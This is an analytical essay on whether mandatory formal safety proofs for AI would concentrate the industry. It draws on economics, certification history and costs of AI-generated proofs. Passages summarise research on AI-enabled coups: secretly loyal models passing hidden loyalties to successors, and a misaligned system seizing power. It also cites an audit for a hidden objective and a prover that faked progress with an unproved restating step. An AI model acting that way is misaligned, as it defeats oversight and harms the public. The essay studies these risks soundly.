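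In Gan's model, requiring all three labs to raise their safety research from 5% to 25% of their computing power lowers the chance of catastrophe only to 54%, because the labs respond by racing faster. A proof requirement would act as a speed limit if proofs took years. If AI made proofs quick, the requirement would be closer to compulsory safety spending, and the labs would keep racing in whatever the proofs didn't cover.

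Gan's model also supports an argument against concentration. If every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would all slow to the same pace as under the common limit. Real publication is slower and less complete, and it would also help foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

Even two firms may race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can observe each other. They always race if the risk of disaster is low enough. At intermediate risk they may either race or hold back, and at high risk racing is no longer a stable outcome. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide what their unreleased systems can do.

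A national law can't set the number of competitors worldwide. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns, and warns that the least cautious could decide the outcome. A law that drove out careful developers at home would reduce the number of competitors but leave careless ones operating abroad.

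### Inspecting a few developers

The practical argument for having fewer developers, that each can be reviewed more closely, is easier to accept. If a government has 60 qualified reviewers, it can assign 20 to each of three developers but only two to each of 30. There are already few enough frontier developers for the first arrangement. Lawfare notes that every major frontier lab except xAI belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, though membership is voluntary and the forum has no legal powers. Inspectors with access to unreleased models would also reduce the secrecy that makes restraint hard in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

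Having fewer developers might also make theft harder, since thieves would have fewer security systems to attack. But *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that a single large project would attract more determined attackers, and that governments could demand strong security from several companies.

Much of the benefit may be available without losing any firms. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, proposes that US antitrust policy make room for labs to test models jointly, share information and pool resources for safety. American competition authorities already allow some of this. According to Gan, the Department of Justice's guidance is to judge qualifying research ventures and standards work under a "rule of reason", weighing benefits against harm to competition. The rule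 would not apply to an agreement on prices.

### The danger of concentrated control

The opposing view is that the small group left in charge could be as dangerous as the race. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how a few people could use AI more capable than the best human experts to seize a country. Today even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. AI systems could replace them and obey a single person. The head of an AI company could also have its AI researchers make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him or her. Those models would pass this loyalty on to their successors, until armies and ministries were using AI with the same hidden loyalty.

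The number of developers matters because rivals are among the few people with the expertise to audit a developer. If one project is far ahead, no outsider has that expertise. When several projects are at a similar level, one developer's systems can monitor another's, and the armed forces do not have to rely on a single supplier. Competition also gives developers a reason to sell their best models, which keeps powerful AI from staying with a few insiders.

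A developer's lead could quickly become overwhelming. Davidson estimated a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone would produce three years' worth of progress at recent rates. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that a single project might race less and invest more in safety, but they would avoid centralising development unless other risks make it necessary.

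Forethought reaches a similar verdict with much less confidence in its discussion of a single Western project. It judges centralisation "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power, and warns against being very confident of the opposite. It also expects competition to improve safety in some ways, since companies have reasons to scrutinise each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

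These arguments are strongest against a single project. A proof requirement that left three or four frontier developers would preserve most of their ability to check one another, though Davidson and colleagues are still concerned about having only a handful of projects.

### Shared flaws and firms too important to stop

The number of developers also affects how likely it is that one model, or every model, is flawed. Suppose each developer's model independently has a 5% chance of a serious hidden flaw (an invented figure). With two developers, the chance that at least one model is flawed is about 10%, and the chance that both are is one in 400. With six, the chance of at least one flawed model rises to about 26%, while the chance that all six are flawed falls to about one in 64 million. Fewer developers are therefore safer if a single flawed model could cause a catastrophe, but more are safer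 if society can cope as long as some models still work.

Assuming that developers' mistakes are independent is generous, especially under a proof requirement. Developers who reuse the same specification and world model to save money would also share any mistakes in them. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that firms also become more likely to release products too early as their technologies become more alike.

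Outsiders would have fewer ways to find such flaws if the rule discouraged developers from releasing open-weight models. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment in which auditors looked for a hidden objective in a model. Those with access to the training data found it, but a team that could only question the model and read its answers did not.

A regulator may also come to depend on firms that it can't stop without doing too much harm. Withdrawing a certificate from one of ten equal suppliers affects a tenth of users, who have nine alternatives, whereas with two equal suppliers it affects half. Hospitals and ministries would then press the regulator to overlook a failed proof.

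*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how the US government has dealt with its few leading AI firms. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Both restrictions ended within weeks, after informal negotiations. So a government can still stop a leading developer, at least briefly, but the terms for lifting the restriction may be private. Ramzanali and Lenhart want an expert agency that requires safety testing and encourages competition.

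### What the two sides disagree about

Let p be the chance of a catastrophic accident without the rule, f the fraction by which the proofs would reduce that chance, and a the added chance of an equally bad abuse of power because fewer developers remain. The rule makes the world safer if fp is greater than a.

Suppose concentration adds two percentage points to the danger of abuse. Someone who puts the accident risk, p, at 75%, as in Gan's main scenario, should favour the rule if proofs remove more than about 3% of that risk. At 10%, proofs would have to remove more than 20% of it. At 1%, even removing all of it would not make up for the concentration. Forethought puts the risk from misaligned AI below 10% and says that a much higher figure could reverse its conclusion. The two estimates are not directly comparable, because the 75% applies only to a race at full speed, but they show how widely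 starting assumptions differ.

People also disagree about how much of the total danger narrow specifications would cover. A proof that an AI can't leave its permitted network, for example, removes one route to disaster but leaves others open. Nobody has measured this, and a supporter of the rule needs at least a rough estimate.

The value of having fewer developers depends on which ones disappear. The specialised firms most at risk under the entry model, such as makers of X-ray software, are neither racing towards AGI nor in a position to stage a coup, so losing them would reduce competition with almost no gain in safety. The Civitas Institute, a think tank, argues more generally that a protected market serves the public poorly, whether mergers or regulations protect it. Concentration is acceptable only if it comes with safety proofs for the systems that could cause a catastrophe.

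Concentration may also raise the risk of losing control to AI, which the proofs were supposed to reduce. A comment on the LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who uses AI to seize a country must trust the AI with the job and can't easily have people supervise it. A misaligned system could then take power for itself.

### Writing limits on power into the specification

A proof requirement could reduce a as well as p, because a specification can forbid some abuses of power. Davidson and colleagues suggest, for instance, that large groups of military AI systems should act only on orders that several officials have approved. A program can check digital signatures, so a developer could prove that no order takes effect without, say, three valid ones. The proof wouldn't show that the three officials are independent. Software could also confirm that a model in use has the same digital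 fingerprint as the one auditors examined, which would catch later tampering but not a loyalty the auditors had missed.

Other rules on their list are hard to formalise. They want AI systems to obey the law, but admit it is unclear how a system should interpret the law when opposing parties make contradictory claims, as they would during a coup. Some steps towards seizing power are also legal. Their rule that armed forces should buy AI from several independent projects would be harder to follow if a proof requirement reduced the number of suppliers.

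The people best placed to write these limits are often those the limits should restrain. Company leaders have the technical staff, and a head of state may control the agency that approves the text. Wheeler, in *The empty national AI policy framework*, asks whether AI's rules will be set by "those who wield its power or by democratic institutions answerable to the public". Davidson and colleagues propose showing the full rules for high-stakes systems to a group that includes legislators from all major parties, and publishing as much as security allows.

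Tegmark and Omohundro's chip-level rule would make that choice matter more, because whoever could change the specification could decide which AI systems run on every covered chip, including chips owned by political opponents. A legislature could require several bodies to approve any change to the specification, including one controlled by the opposition.

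## What costly certification did to competition in other industries

No jurisdiction requires safety proofs for AI, so nobody can test the entrenchment claim directly. But economists have measured how entry, prices and market shares changed when governments introduced or relaxed other expensive rules. The most convincing studies compare the affected products with similar ones that the rule didn't cover. This is possible when a regulator changes its rules for contact lenses, but very hard when a law covers most of the internet.

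### Whether small firms pay more

The critics expect compliance to take a smaller share of a firm's budget as the firm grows. Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) tested this across the US economy in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*. They rated 19,636 job tasks by how closely each concerned regulation, then combined the ratings with wage data from about 1.2 million workplaces between 2002 and 2014 to calculate the share of each firm's wage bill spent on complying with regulation. That share averaged 1.34% on their narrowest definition.

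The share of the wage bill that firms spend on compliance rises with size until a firm has about 500 employees, then falls. At its peak, the share is 47% higher than in the smallest firms and 18% higher than in the largest. These figures imply that the share is about 25% higher in the largest firms than in the smallest, the reverse of what critics would expect from their arithmetic. Trebbi and colleagues attribute the rise partly to rules that exempt small businesses. Above 500 employees, the share falls because large firms gain economies of scale by giving the work to specialists.

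The study covers only firms that are in business, so firms that never opened don't appear in the data. It also leaves out the one-time cost of learning the rules and setting up systems to follow them, which Trebbi and colleagues accept may be a substantial barrier. A safety proof would be mostly that kind of cost, because a developer must pay for it before selling anything. It could also be a far larger expense. American firms spend a percent or two of wages on compliance, while the hypothetical $50 million proof would take half of a small developer's revenue. So the study refutes the idea that regulation always burdens the smallest firms most, but provides little evidence about the effect of a very large cost with no exemption.

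### Privacy law and the market for web tools

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, restricts how firms handle the personal data of people in the EU. It applies to firms of every size anywhere in the world that serve EU residents, and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue. Unlike a requirement for safety proofs, it doesn't make firms get approval before they sell a product.

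Most websites use other companies' tools to place adverts, count visitors or host videos. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, recorded which vendors supplied more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, always connecting as if from France. Within a week of the deadline, the average site had cut its vendors from 14.5 to 12.4.

The sites mostly kept the big vendors. Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. Ten equal firms score 10 × 10² = 1,000, and a monopoly scores 100² = 10,000. The index for all web vendors rose from 146 to 171, or 17%. The table covers the four main categories. Its last column gives the share of cases in which a site that had used both the leading vendor and a competitor, and then dropped one, kept the leader.

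| Category | Index before GDPR | Index a week after | Contests won by the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 348 | 436 | 98.9% (Google) |
| Hosting | 1,892 | 1,936 | 74.3% (Google) |
| Audience measurement | 4,116 | 4,355 | 93.5% (Google) |
| Social media | 4,251 | 4,412 | 87.2% (Facebook) |

The vendors' own compliance costs can hardly explain a change that happened mostly within two days. The websites chose the larger vendors, perhaps because they seemed less legally risky. Visitors' preferences don't seem to have mattered, since concentration rose whether or not a site asked for consent.

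Johnson and colleagues describe privacy compliance as often subjective and difficult to observe, so websites had to rely mostly on reputation. A hospital buying AI might be just as cautious, but it could at least check a start-up's proof. If it doubted the proof's specification, it might still prefer a well-known developer.

By the end of 2018, the index for all vendors had returned to its old level, although advertising was still 6.3% more concentrated than before. Regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have become less careful about complying. Vendor use had also been growing for years, and without a clean group of unaffected sites, Johnson and colleagues couldn't separate that growth from a fading effect of the law. The sudden change in May is convincing evidence that the law favoured large vendors at first. We don't know whether strict enforcement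 would have made the advantage permanent. That matters for AI because a rule enforced by computer chips would be very strict.

### Disappearing apps

Evidence that GDPR drove small producers out altogether is weaker. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps on Google Play between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47%. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell by nearly as much, so the missing apps weren't all ones that few people would have used. In their survey of 650 German developers, one in seven reported withdrawing an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app that was already built.

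Janßen and colleagues also had no comparison group that was clearly unaffected by the law. In the year after GDPR took effect, 42% of apps by EU developers disappeared, compared with between 38% and 50% of apps from six other countries, including India and Japan. Janßen and colleagues think the law affected developers everywhere, but the figures are also consistent with a cause other than the law.

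In a 2022 response from the University of Oxford, Kollnig and Binns suggest that it might have been Google's new effort to clear outdated and low-quality apps out of its store. Google's store lost more than 116,000 apps on one day in March, almost two months before the law took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, had no comparable drop.

The response seriously weakens the claim about disappearing apps. It weakens the claim about new apps less, because Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps also halved in Apple's store. That decline began before the deadline, so developers may have anticipated the law, or the market may have been filling up anyway.

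If the law was responsible for what happened to app makers, that is a worrying precedent for people who modify open-weight models, many of whom also earn little or nothing from their work.

A rule can also hurt firms while raising their costs only slightly. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, compared EU firms with similar American ones and estimated that GDPR made data 22% more expensive but raised total production costs by only 0.1% to 0.6%. In *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022), Frey and Presidente estimated that profits fell by 8% on average, and by almost twice that at small technology companies. The two estimates are more consistent than they seem, because profit is a small share of revenue. A firm with a 5% margin whose costs rise by 0.4% loses nearly 8% of its profit.

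### What happened when regulators relaxed approval

American medical device rules are more like a proof requirement because many manufacturers need permission before they can sell. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class III devices generally need clinical evidence, and approval costs $75 million on average. For Class II, a manufacturer usually has to show only that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which costs $24 million and delays the launch by ten months. Class I devices generally need no review. The cost figures are rough because they come from a survey of 204 mostly young companies that reported their own spending. They are still the closest real match for the hypothetical $50 million, although a manufacturer pays once per device rather than every year.

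The FDA sometimes moves a type of device to a lower regulatory class. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) compared such types with similar ones that stayed where they were, after checking that the two groups had previously followed the same trends. After the FDA moved twelve types from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, the number of firms submitting a device for the first time rose by 600%, but only from 0.1 a year to 0.7. Submissions from the firms with the least FDA experience rose by about 850%, compared with 50% for the most experienced.

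This is the best evidence that expensive approval keeps new firms out, and the size of the effect is plausible. Under the entry model used earlier, if approval were a firm's only fixed cost, cutting it from $75 million to $24 million would multiply the number of firms plus one by √(75/24), or about 1.8. A market with an assumed five firms could then support four or five more. At 0.6 extra newcomers a year, they would take about eight years to arrive.

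Many of the firms that had stayed away, however, were established device makers. In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, which discusses an earlier draft, Fiedler notes that only about 30% of the additional devices came from new entrants, and the rest came from companies that already made other devices. By the same logic, a costly proof for X-ray software might deter a large technology company, as well as start-ups, from challenging the market leader.

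More competition didn't always lower prices. When devices moved from Class III to Class II, the prices of the medical procedures that used them hardly changed. When devices moved from Class II to Class I, the number of new firms filing patents rose by 72% and procedure prices fell by 32%. The 32% figure is less reliable than the others. It covers 15 device types that a language model matched to procedures, and when human coders matched a larger set of devices, the fall was about 13%.

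Rogers found no significant rise in serious incidents after the moves from Class III to Class II, though the preferred estimate suggests more hospitalisations. After the moves to Class I, incidents fell. Rogers attributes this largely to lawsuits. FDA clearance had given manufacturers a legal defence, and losing that defence gave them a reason to be careful, especially if they had enough money to be worth suing. A legislator writing a proof requirement would have to decide whether a valid proof protects a developer in court. If it did, the largest firms would benefit most.

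This evidence doesn't show that AI developers could safely do without review. The FDA chose to reclassify devices whose risks it already understood. Rogers estimates that moving a device out of Class III increases risk unless the device has been on the market for about 30 years, and AI developers often replace their models within months.

### The extra cost of going first

The first firm to seek approval for a new kind of product often faces a longer review than those that follow. Ariel Stern of Harvard Business School studied 30 years of FDA decisions in research published in 2017. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, which summarizes an earlier draft, reports that the first device of a new kind spent about 34% longer in review than the next one. Stern estimated that this delay of a little over seven months would cost the pioneer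 at least 7% of the revenue expected over the product's lifetime.

Small firms are less likely to be the first to market a new kind of device. The proportion of financially constrained firms was 25% to 52% lower among pioneers than among followers. The delay may not be the only cause, since inventing a new kind of device is also expensive.

Stern argues that the delay arose mainly because the FDA was unsure how to judge the evidence and firms were unsure what to submit, and less because the technology was new. When the agency published guidance for nine kinds of device, approval times for later entrants fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months.

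A formal specification is the most exact form of guidance. If a regulator published one before anyone applied, a pioneer might escape most of this delay. If the regulator wrote it while examining the first product, that product's developer would bear the delay and its competitors could then use the finished specification. This could help entrants at the frontier, where the pioneers are mostly large firms, but it would hurt a small developer with an unusual product.

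### Security certificates

Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, has included formal verification for decades. A vendor writes down what its product protects against, an accredited laboratory examines the product, and a national body issues the certificate. At EAL7, the highest of the standard's seven levels of rigour, the vendor must formally verify the design, as Lazarus Alliance's *Common Criteria and NIST Evaluation* explains.

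*Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (2022) counts 1,619 certified products at the end of 2021, most of them around level 4. According to *Common Criteria Evaluations*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, a level 2 evaluation costs $100,000 to $170,000 and takes four to six months. A level 4 evaluation costs $300,000 to $750,000 and takes one to two years. There are no comparable public figures for level 7 (EAL7).

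Even a laboratory fee of $750,000, the top of the level 4 range, would do little to reduce competition by itself. Certificates typically last five years, so the fee comes to $150,000 a year. In the specialised market used earlier, where ten firms each have ordinary fixed costs of $5 million a year, the entry model predicts that 9.8 would remain. The true effect is larger because the fee doesn't cover the vendor's own work, such as redesigning the product and writing the documents.

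The delay is more serious. In FCW's *GAO* (2006), a Cisco manager said that evaluations should take six months at most but commonly took 10 to 18 months, and that products could be obsolete by the time they passed. US government agencies often found only older versions on the approved list. A large vendor can sell those versions while it waits, but a start-up whose only product is awaiting certification can't sell to these agencies at all. FCW also reports that federal auditors criticised the US scheme for having no evidence that certification made products more secure.

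The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which runs the scheme, later moved to shared requirements for each type of product. NIAP (2023) tells vendors that this means more predictability, greater speed and lower cost. This claim is promotional, but it agrees with Stern's finding about guidance. The change made the scheme faster but moved American evaluations away from the highest levels of assurance, the part that most resembles a proof.

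Few products have reached EAL7, but some came from small suppliers. The Dutch security company Fox-IT earned the certification for a data diode, a device that lets data flow in only one direction. Prove & Run, a French start-up founded in 2009, earned it in 2019 for a small operating system. These cases suggest that a small firm can produce high-assurance evidence when the product is compact and the property to be proved is narrow. They are little evidence that it could do so for a system as large as a chatbot.

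Smart cards, such as bank cards and electronic passports, account for 32% of all certificates, according to *Chain of trust* (2024). A handful of companies, including Infineon, NXP and STMicroelectronics, make most of the chips. High-level certificates are normal in this market, but they may contribute little to its concentration, because chip-making is expensive and needs large volumes anyway.

Makers of smart-card software can build on a chip's existing certificate and have only the new part examined. This helps entrants but makes them depend on the chip maker to keep its evidence current. When certificates build on one another, German and Dutch authorities require a fresh evaluation of the oldest one every 18 months.

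### Aircraft and railways

Regulators in the United States and Europe accept DO-178C, an industry standard from 2011, as the usual way to show that flight software is fit for use. It sets 71 objectives for software whose failure could cause a crash and 26 for software whose failure would have only minor effects. A supplement, DO-333, allows but does not require manufacturers to replace some tests and reviews with formal proofs. Airbus had already replaced some tests of the A380's software with proofs. Nobody publishes reliable figures that separate the cost of certification from the cost of writing the software so carefully.

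Airbus and Boeing dominate the market for large airliners, but the software standard is not a major reason. Lockheed decided to stop making airliners in 1981, a year before the standard's first version appeared, and Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997. Developing a new airliner can cost more than $10 billion, of which software certification is a small part.

Certifying a whole aircraft can still delay a rich entrant. Comac, a Chinese state-owned company, won approval in China for its C919 airliner in 2022. Three years later, the head of the European regulator expected European approval to take another three to six years. Politics may have contributed to the delay, but Comac's money was clearly not enough to prevent it.

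Entrants have done better in cockpit electronics for small aircraft. Garmin, founded in 1989, won approval in 1994 for a satellite navigation receiver that pilots could use to approach an airport in poor visibility, and it later led the market. Dynon started with displays for home-built aircraft, which need no such approval, and began selling to owners of factory-built aircraft after the American regulator eased its requirements in 2016. Garmin's success shows a new firm can get through certification, but Dynon's later arrival suggests the rules had kept some other firms out.

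Railway companies have been buying software with proofs for longer than any other industry. A European standard for railway software long "highly recommended" formal methods at its two highest safety levels. For the driverless Line 14 of the Paris Metro, which opened in 1998, the French company Matra Transport proved about 28,000 mathematical statements covering 86,000 lines of safety-critical code. Later tests found no bugs in that code.

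Today a few large groups supply most railway signalling in Europe. The European Commission blocked a merger of Siemens' and Alstom's rail businesses in 2019, partly because of its effect on signalling, and Hitachi bought Thales' signalling business in 2024. Mergers contributed to the concentration, and so did the railways' old national systems, since a network that has installed one supplier's equipment can't easily switch to another's. Nobody appears to have compared similar signalling markets with and without formal proofs, so the effect of the proofs is unknown. The market has at least some room for specialists, such as the French engineering company ClearSy, which sells formally proved controllers for platform doors.

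### Borrowing the first firm's evidence

Approval has harmed competition least where newcomers can use evidence that someone else has already paid for. Before 1984, a company that wanted to copy a modern American drug often had to repeat the original maker's trials. The Hatch–Waxman Act let copiers rely on those trials if they showed that their version had the same active ingredient and reached the bloodstream in the same way.

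Generic drugs grew from about 19% of American prescriptions in 1984 to about 90%, though insurers and state laws encouraged the switch too. A 2019 FDA analysis found that manufacturers' prices were 39% below the brand's earlier price with a single generic competitor, and over 95% below it with six or more.

Generic makers also benefit from the trust that FDA approval creates. Most patients have never heard of the company that made their tablets, but take them because the FDA has approved them. Indian manufacturers with no reputation among patients in the United States became some of the country's largest suppliers.

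The method works less well when the copy can't be identical. Copies of drugs made in living cells never match the original exactly, so regulators have required far more evidence for them. In 2009 the US Federal Trade Commission estimated that developing such a copy would cost $100 million to $200 million, compared with $1 million to $5 million for an ordinary generic. Neural networks are closer to these drugs than to ordinary generics, because an entrant that reused a specification and a world model would still need its own proof.

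Original drug makers also received temporary protection in exchange. For a new chemical drug, competitors generally can't rely on the maker's trial data for at least five years. A proof requirement would raise the question of whether AI developers should get similar protection, because a developer may not pay for a world model that competitors can use immediately.

Testing can help buyers, too. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, studied stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open, in Europe and in the United States, where testing requirements are stricter. They found signs that buyers learned something valuable from the American tests. Such tests could help an unknown firm with a good product win buyers' trust, but the firm would have to wait longer and pay more to enter the market. In Rogers' study of established devices, the delay and expense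 seem to have mattered more than the gain in trust, since more newcomers entered when approval requirements were relaxed.

Some medical AI already needs certification. In the United States, software that reads medical scans usually counts as a Class II device, and the FDA has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI. In 2018 the start-up Viz.ai won authorisation for software that alerts doctors to a possible stroke, the first product of its kind. A few months later the FDA cleared a product for detecting bleeding in the brain from another start-up, Aidoc, which had shown that it was substantially equivalent to Viz.ai's. The approval process didn't reserve this market for large companies, and Viz.ai's authorisation made it easier for Aidoc to get clearance.

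The equivalence route is cheap partly because it requires little of applicants. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, judged the route insufficient to assure safety. Viz.ai and Aidoc had to supply evidence that their software performed well, but they did not have to prove anything about how it would behave on every possible scan.

### Carrying the evidence over to AI

The device studies are the best guide to what would happen to specialised AI developers. Judging by them, far fewer new firms would enter if approval cost tens of millions of dollars per product, and the least experienced would be the most likely to stay away. The 600% figure doesn't apply to AI, because it comes from 12 types of established device and a starting rate of one newcomer per decade. A regulator could probably prevent some of the damage by publishing its specification early and accepting shared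 evidence.

Other industries' experience with certification is a poor guide to how safety proofs would affect frontier AI developers. Development costs in the billions limited the number of airliner makers long before software certification could, and they probably do the same for makers of the largest AI models. Proof requirements would be more likely to harm competition among these developers through delays like those caused by security evaluations, unless incumbents had to wait equally long for each release.

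It was possible to comply with all these rules, but nobody can yet prove that a general-purpose chatbot is harmless. The closest precedent is EAL7, where vendors certified narrow properties of small products, while most buyers of larger systems accepted less demanding certificates. If the same happened with AI, legislators would either limit the proof requirement to narrow properties or weaken it until ordinary products could pass.

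The historical costs may also soon be out of date. Better computers make proof search much cheaper, but not clinical trials, which need patients, or security evaluations, which need laboratory staff. No earlier industry had AI that could do the most difficult part of the certification work.

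## How much of the cost of a safety proof AI can remove

AI can now find many proofs for a small fraction of what people used to charge, so past prices are a poor guide to what a safety proof will cost. But meeting a proof requirement also involves other work, and the share of the work AI can do differs greatly between a theorem, an ordinary program and an AI system.

### What a proof cost when people wrote it

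The best-documented large proof about software is for seL4, the operating system core that Kleppmann used as an example. seL4 has 8,700 lines of C code, and in 2009 its developers finished proving that the code never behaves in a way its specification rules out. The proof covered 7,500 of those lines and was 200,000 lines long, or about 3,500 printed pages, according to *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4.

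Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, give the effort behind each part.

| Part of the project | Person-years | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 | 10% |
| Proof tools, frameworks and libraries | 9 | 40% |
| Specifications | 0.5 | 2% |
| Proofs | 11 | 48% |

The project cost $362 per line of code, or about $3.1 million in total. Klein and colleagues estimate that, because the tools now exist, building and verifying another kernel the same way would take eight person-years, six of them for verification, and cost $127 per line.

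Conventional certification costs more than seL4's proof did. An industry rule of thumb for EAL6, the second-highest level of the Common Criteria security standard, is $1,000 per line, which would be $8.7 million for seL4. According to seL4's certification page, the standard requires formal methods only at its top two levels, and only down to the design. It doesn't require a proof that the code follows the design. The seL4 team proved that too, for about a third of the price. The comparison favors proofs a little, because the $1,000 per line presumably also covers the standard's other demands, such as tests and reviews of how the vendor develops its products.

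Software without proofs was cheaper still, though by less than one might expect. Pistachio, an earlier kernel from a university team, cost between a third and a half as much, according to microkerneldude's *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a post on the seL4 team's blog.

If AI had written all the proofs for free, the original project would have cost about half as much. A repeat, with the tools already in place, would have cost less than a third of the estimate. The specifications cost so little partly because engineers broadly agree on what an operating system core should do, and partly because some of the work on them was done during the proofs. The first stage of proving led to about 300 changes in the most abstract specification and 200 in a more detailed one, roughly half of them related to design bugs. An AI that took over the proofs would run into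 the same problems, and someone would still have to decide how to resolve them.

### Cheap proofs in mathematics

The cost of a proof has fallen furthest in mathematics, where somebody else has usually written the statement to prove. AlphaProof Nexus is a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes a proof in Lean, reads the proof checker's error messages and tries again. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran it on 353 open problems from the collection of the mathematician Paul Erdős. It solved nine, including two that had been open for 56 years, at a computing cost of a few hundred dollars per problem.

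That price doesn't include the 344 failures. If every attempt had cost $300, the nine proofs would have cost almost $12,000 each, and the true figure was probably higher because failed searches tend to run longer. A developer under a proof requirement would also have to pay for failed searches. Tsoukalas and colleagues found that the system often failed by moving the whole difficulty into one unproved step that restated the problem, or by relying on published results that didn't exist.

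Problems with known answers show the trend more clearly. PutnamBench is a set of 672 problems from an American undergraduate competition, translated into Lean. In July 2026, the French company Mistral AI reported in *Leanstral 1.5* (2026) that its free open-weight prover solved 587 of them for about $4 each. It estimated that an earlier rival with nearly the same score had cost at least $300 per problem. By the end of October, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (*h1*, 2026) had solved 598 using a general-purpose open-weight model in a simple loop with the proof checker. Attempting the entire set cost them about $730, an average of $1.08 per problem.

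Harder problems cost more, but not enormously more. With a stronger model and a limit of $38 per problem, the same loop solved 90 of 100 algebra problems at or above the level of doctoral qualifying exams. Its longest proof in any of the experiments had 7,124 lines. The seL4 proof is 28 times as long, though the comparison is rough because it uses a different proof language.

These results leave little doubt that proof search is becoming cheap when the statement to be proved is clear and a good library of earlier results exists. Tsoukalas and colleagues note that they succeeded mainly in fields where Lean's library is mature. A safety proof about a new kind of product would often have no such library to build on.

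### Proofs about ordinary software

AI has also begun to prove properties of real programs, as with the 123 libraries that Anthropic's Claude checked. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes an automated workflow at GitHub that studies a codebase, writes specifications for it and proves theorems in Lean, with almost no human labour. On three real codebases, it produced more than 1,200 checked theorems and found bugs in a drone's autopilot. The number of theorems is hard to interpret, because an AI that chooses its own specifications can choose easy ones. The bugs are better evidence that some of the theorems mattered.

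Mistral AI tried a similar experiment on 57 code repositories. Leanstral 1.5 inferred what each piece of code was meant to do, stated that as a property and tried up to four times to prove it. If every attempt failed, it tried to disprove the property. This flagged 47 violated properties, of which 11 pointed to genuine bugs, five of them previously unreported. One was an overflow at the largest number the program could hold, a case that ordinary tests easily miss. The other 36 properties didn't point to genuine bugs, which suggests that the AI had often misread the programmer's intention.

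*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes the most ambitious project, in which Hickey alone directed a small group of AI agents for five weeks, using consumer AI subscriptions and never reviewing a proof. They produced a verified compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions), a verified program for running several tasks at once, a processor design that was sent to a chip manufacturer, and more than 320,000 lines of mathematics in Lean.

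In the version of the chip Hickey measured, Lean had checked the designs for only 288 of the 902 storage elements, or 32%. AI agents had written the rest in an ordinary hardware language. Programs other than Lean checked several of the links between the proofs and the physical design.

According to Hickey's records, the agents wrote about 57,000 lines of Lean and generated 28 million tokens during the last five days, while he worked with them for just over 37 hours. At an assumed $25 per million tokens, the output would have cost about $700, plus the cost of the input tokens. At an assumed $150 an hour, his time would have cost $5,600. The proofs were cheap, but the project still needed a specialist working nearly full-time. Hickey is a former assistant professor at Caltech who built his own proof system, and he doesn't claim that other people could repeat the result.

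No one has established how much verification now adds to the cost of an AI-written program. Hickey's project measured this as a ratio and circulated the result internally, but withdrew it the same day when another run changed the ratio by a factor of 52. In one of the three runs, verification multiplied the cost by between 10 and 100, a range the project had just ruled out.

A proof that takes little human work can also leave part of a program uncovered. Verified Software's *AI is rewriting the world's software. Who checks the math?* reports that an AI rewrote the zlib compression library in Lean with minimal human guidance. The tester kirancodes later crashed the verified program, and explains that its module for reading ZIP archives had no theorems. A 156-byte file could list its contents as exabytes in size, and the program would try to reserve that much memory. Proving that the module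 rejected such files would probably have been easy.

### Proofs about AI systems

None of these projects proved anything about how a large neural network behaves. People have proved properties of neural networks for years, but only for small ones.

A well-known example is an experimental system of 45 networks that advises aircraft how to avoid each other. Each network has about 13,000 parameters and 300 units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. A verifier has to cover every combination of units that might be passing numbers on, and there are up to 2³⁰⁰ of these, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues showed how to rule out most combinations without examining them one by one, and proved several properties of the system. They also proved that verifying networks of this kind is NP-complete in general, which means that nobody knows a method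 that is fast in every case.

Researchers have since handled much larger networks. An annual competition for verification tools has included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but the tools only had to check whether small changes to particular images would change its answer. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters, almost 5,000 times as many. Its users can also type anything, so a proof about inputs close to a few examples would cover hardly any of its use.

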